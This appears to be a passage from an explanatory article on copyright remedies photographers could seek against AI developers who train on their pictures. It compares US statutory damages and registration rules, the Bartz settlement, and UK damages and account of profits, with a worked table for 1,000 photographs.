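An American copyright owner who proves infringement can claim either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or *statutory damages*, a sum the court sets within fixed limits without proof of loss. According to govinfo's text of section 504, the limits are:

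- $750 to $30,000 per work in an ordinary case;
- up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful;
- as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was infringing.

The award depends on the number of works, not the number of copies. According to the congressional notes published with the statute on govinfo, one infringer owes a single sum for each work "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". A developer that loads a photograph ten times therefore faces the same range as one that loads it once. But if five unconnected companies unlawfully train on the same photograph, its owner can seek a separate award from each.

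Many photographers cannot claim statutory damages because they did not register their pictures in time. Under the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, the owner of an American work must register it, or have tried and been refused, before suing, but the owner of a foreign work can sue without registering. Neither can recover statutory damages or lawyers' fees for infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registered a published work within three months of first publication.

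Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on 1 March and a developer copies it on 1 April. Statutory damages are available if the photographer registers the picture by the end of May, but not if the photographer waits until news of the training appears a year later. Even if the developer downloads the picture again after registration, statutory damages may still be unavailable, because courts often treat repeated copying by the same defendant as one continuing infringement. Photographers can register up to 750 pictures in one application, so registration is easier for those who do it routinely.

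Without timely registration, the photographer must prove actual damages, often a lost licence fee, or claim a share of the developer's profits. For a profits claim, the photographer has to prove only the developer's gross revenue. The developer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from sources other than the photograph. If the model was trained on a million pictures, those other sources should account for most of the profit.

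A US court cannot award statutory damages against a non-profit educational institution, library or archive that reasonably believed its copying was fair use. The lab would probably qualify. The non-profit dataset builder would have to show that it was one of these bodies, perhaps by arguing that its collection is an archive. State universities are generally immune from all copyright damages under the Supreme Court's decision in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). Commercial developers have neither protection, but a reasonable belief in fair use would help them to argue that any infringement was not wilful.

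### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers in an AI copyright case shows how much registration matters. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known in a US copyright case, on 20 July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, four times the ordinary statutory minimum. The settlement covers 482,460 books. Owners qualified only if they had registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Duplicates and the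 registration rule probably each explain part of the difference.

The sum reflects the risks both sides faced at trial. Statutory damages for 482,460 works would have cost Anthropic about $362 million at the minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, although the court noted that such a large award to a class might have violated Anthropic's right to due process. The authors could have lost and received nothing.

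Alsup had already held that training was fair use, so the settlement does not set a price for it. The class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including for training, but kept any claims about Claude's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. Some objectors also wanted it to delete its models, but the court said that deletion went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. A photographer whose pictures came from public web pages could cite the $3,000 figure in negotiations, but would have a weaker claim than an author whose book came from a pirate site.

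### UK damages, profits and delivery up

The UK has no copyright register, so a photographer can sue without registering the image. It also has no statutory damages. Section 96 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives owners the remedies available for infringement of other property rights, including damages, injunctions and an *account of profits* (an order to hand over the profit made from the infringement).

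Ordinary damages compensate the owner for losses from the infringement. If the owner would have licensed the picture, judges usually estimate the fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed. *UK damages for copyright infringement more than flagrancy* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2015) discusses a loft conversion company that put 21 photographs of another company's work on its website. The judge set ordinary damages at £300, based on the price of stock photographs, but added £6,000 in *additional damages*.

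Section 97 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets a court award additional damages where justice requires them, particularly if the infringement was flagrant or benefited the infringer. Bristows' *Flagrant copyright infringement attracts additional damages* describes them as a discretionary supplement for special circumstances. A developer that got around a paywall would be an obvious candidate, unlike a medical company that deleted each file promptly and had a serious argument under section 28A.

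A developer that wrongly relied on section 28A would still owe ordinary damages. Section 97 excuses only defendants who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the work was in copyright, which is hard to claim about a million recent photographs. US law is more lenient here towards universities, which owe no statutory damages if they reasonably believed their copying was fair use.

A photographer can choose an account of profits instead of damages, but the House of Lords held in 1998 that a claimant who does so cannot also receive additional damages. Suppose a developer made a £5 million profit from a model trained on a million photographs. Even if a judge attributed all of that profit equally to the photographs, each would account for only £5. The judge would probably attribute less to them, because the engineers and computing power also contributed.

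The court can also order *delivery up*, which requires a business to hand over infringing copies in its possession. Deletion directly affects this remedy, because a developer that has erased the photographs has none left to hand over. Saved latents could still be subject to an order, but under the High Court's reasoning in *Getty*, the finished model would not be unless it stored a picture. US courts have a broader power to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. A photographer could try to use this power against a generator that had memorised their work.

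### A thousand photographs

Suppose that one photographer owns 1,000 of the million photographs and registered them all in the US in time, and that the developer has lost on every defence. The UK examples in the table use two licence prices. The first is the 2 to 4 cents per image that Freepik reportedly charged for training. The second comes from the award in the loft case, which works out at about £14 per picture in ordinary damages and £300 with additional damages.

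| Basis of the award | Per photograph | For 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| US statutory damages, innocent infringement | $200 | $200,000 |
| US statutory damages, ordinary minimum | $750 | $750,000 |
| US, at the *Bartz* settlement rate | About $3,000 | About $3 million |
| US statutory damages, ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $30 million |
| US statutory damages, wilful maximum | $150,000 | $150 million |
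| UK damages, at Freepik's reported price | 2 to 4 cents | $20 to $40 |
| UK ordinary damages, at the loft case's rate | About £14 | About £14,300 |
| UK ordinary and additional damages, at the loft case's rate | £300 | £300,000 |

The UK figures are only illustrations. A bulk price for training may be too low for one photographer's best work. The price from the loft company case may be too high, because the company displayed its pictures to customers, which usually costs more than letting software analyse them. A judge would also be unlikely to multiply additional damages by the number of pictures, because those damages depend on the defendant's conduct as a whole.

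The US figures depend on each photograph counting as a separate work. Section 504 treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a developer could argue that 1,000 pictures from one catalogue justify only a single award of between $750 and $150,000. That argument failed in *VHT v. Zillow*, where the Ninth Circuit in 2023 upheld separate awards for 2,700 property photographs because each had independent economic value. The awards were $200 or $800 per photograph, about $1.9 million in total, so actual awards can be much closer to the bottom of the statutory range than the top.

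If the photographer had not registered the pictures in time, the American claim would be much more like the British one, because it would depend on a lost licence fee or a share of profits. The photographer would also have to pay their own lawyers, whereas in the UK the losing side usually pays much of the winner's costs. The Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, which hears smaller cases, limits those costs and has a small claims track for disputes worth up to £10,000.

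The photographer must also discover the copying. The UK government cites a survey by an artists' royalty society in which 22% of respondents had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. Deleting the copies quickly can make the copying even harder to detect.
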